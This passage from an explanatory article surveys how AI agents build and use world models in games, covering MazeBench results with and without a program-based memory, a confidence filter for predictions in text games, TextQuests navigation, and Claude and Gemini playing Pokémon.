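Levels that fit on one screen barely test an agent's map. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. The player has to discover how its lifts, bridges, springs and other devices work. MazeBench is much closer to the game with the key and the locked door.

Astra played once with Schema and once in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it could keep notes and run code. It had visited 95 rooms after 10,000 actions each time. Over the next 10,000, it found 38 new rooms and 13 more gems with Schema, compared with 18 rooms and 5 gems in Codex. By the end of its 36-hour run with Schema, Astra had 33 gems and had visited 139 rooms in 27,819 actions. The fifty best human players had medians of 29 gems and about 137 rooms, and took nearly 66,000 actions on average.

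The gap appeared only after the agents had accumulated a long history, which suggests that exploring was easier than keeping the results usable. After about 20,000 actions, the agent in another run, which wrote its findings as prose, had 6,133 lines of notes, while the program in the Schema run had 2,012 lines. These differences come from too few runs to reliably measure what the program contributes.

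In one episode, an agent combined an old rule with a new layout. Early in the run with Schema, Astra found that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it came to an ice maze in another room. By then, the harness had condensed its context at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program. Astra added the new room's layout, searched for a route to the gem and found one that took 38 actions. Every screen on the route matched the program's prediction.

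### Text games and Pokémon

Text games make it easy to test how an agent uses predictions. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which a language model chose actions with no prediction of what would happen next, a perfect prediction, or an unreliable one. Compared with having no prediction, the model agreed with a teacher's actions more often when predictions were perfect and less often when they were unreliable. The test did not measure whether the model finished its tasks.

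Zhang and colleagues therefore built a system that withholds doubtful predictions. A second language model predicts the result of the action the agent is considering. The system averages the log probabilities that this model assigned to the words in its prediction, converts the average into a confidence between 0 and 1, and shows the agent only predictions above a chosen threshold. It also stores the actual result and, after a wrong prediction, writes a rule to correct the next one. In tests on household tasks and simple science experiments, agents with this system succeeded more often than agents with other predictive models. Like the Schema ablation, this result suggests that an agent must be able to detect when its model is unreliable.

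Classic text adventures depend more on navigation. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the full transcript of their play in 25 such games, but no map. In one game, most of the models climbed a cliff and then had trouble getting back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up, which were in the transcript. At that time, then, a complete record was no substitute for a map. Newer models may well do better, as they have in ARC-AGI-3.

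Most of the region in *Pokémon Red* is off screen. Reinforcement learners relied on frequent extra rewards, but a language model can start with general knowledge of the game from its training data. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the game's eight badges. The model saw the screen, had tools for pressing buttons and moving around, and kept notes in a basic memory. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, never left the house where the story begins.

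A few months later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a near-identical game. It played through software written by an independent developer, which kept a map of the places Gemini had explored. The map may have made a large difference, but the two projects also used different models and gave them different tools and information. The developer warned against comparing them. According to Google's report on Gemini 2.5, the first complete run took about 800 hours, during which the developer kept changing the software. A second run with the finished version took about half as long.
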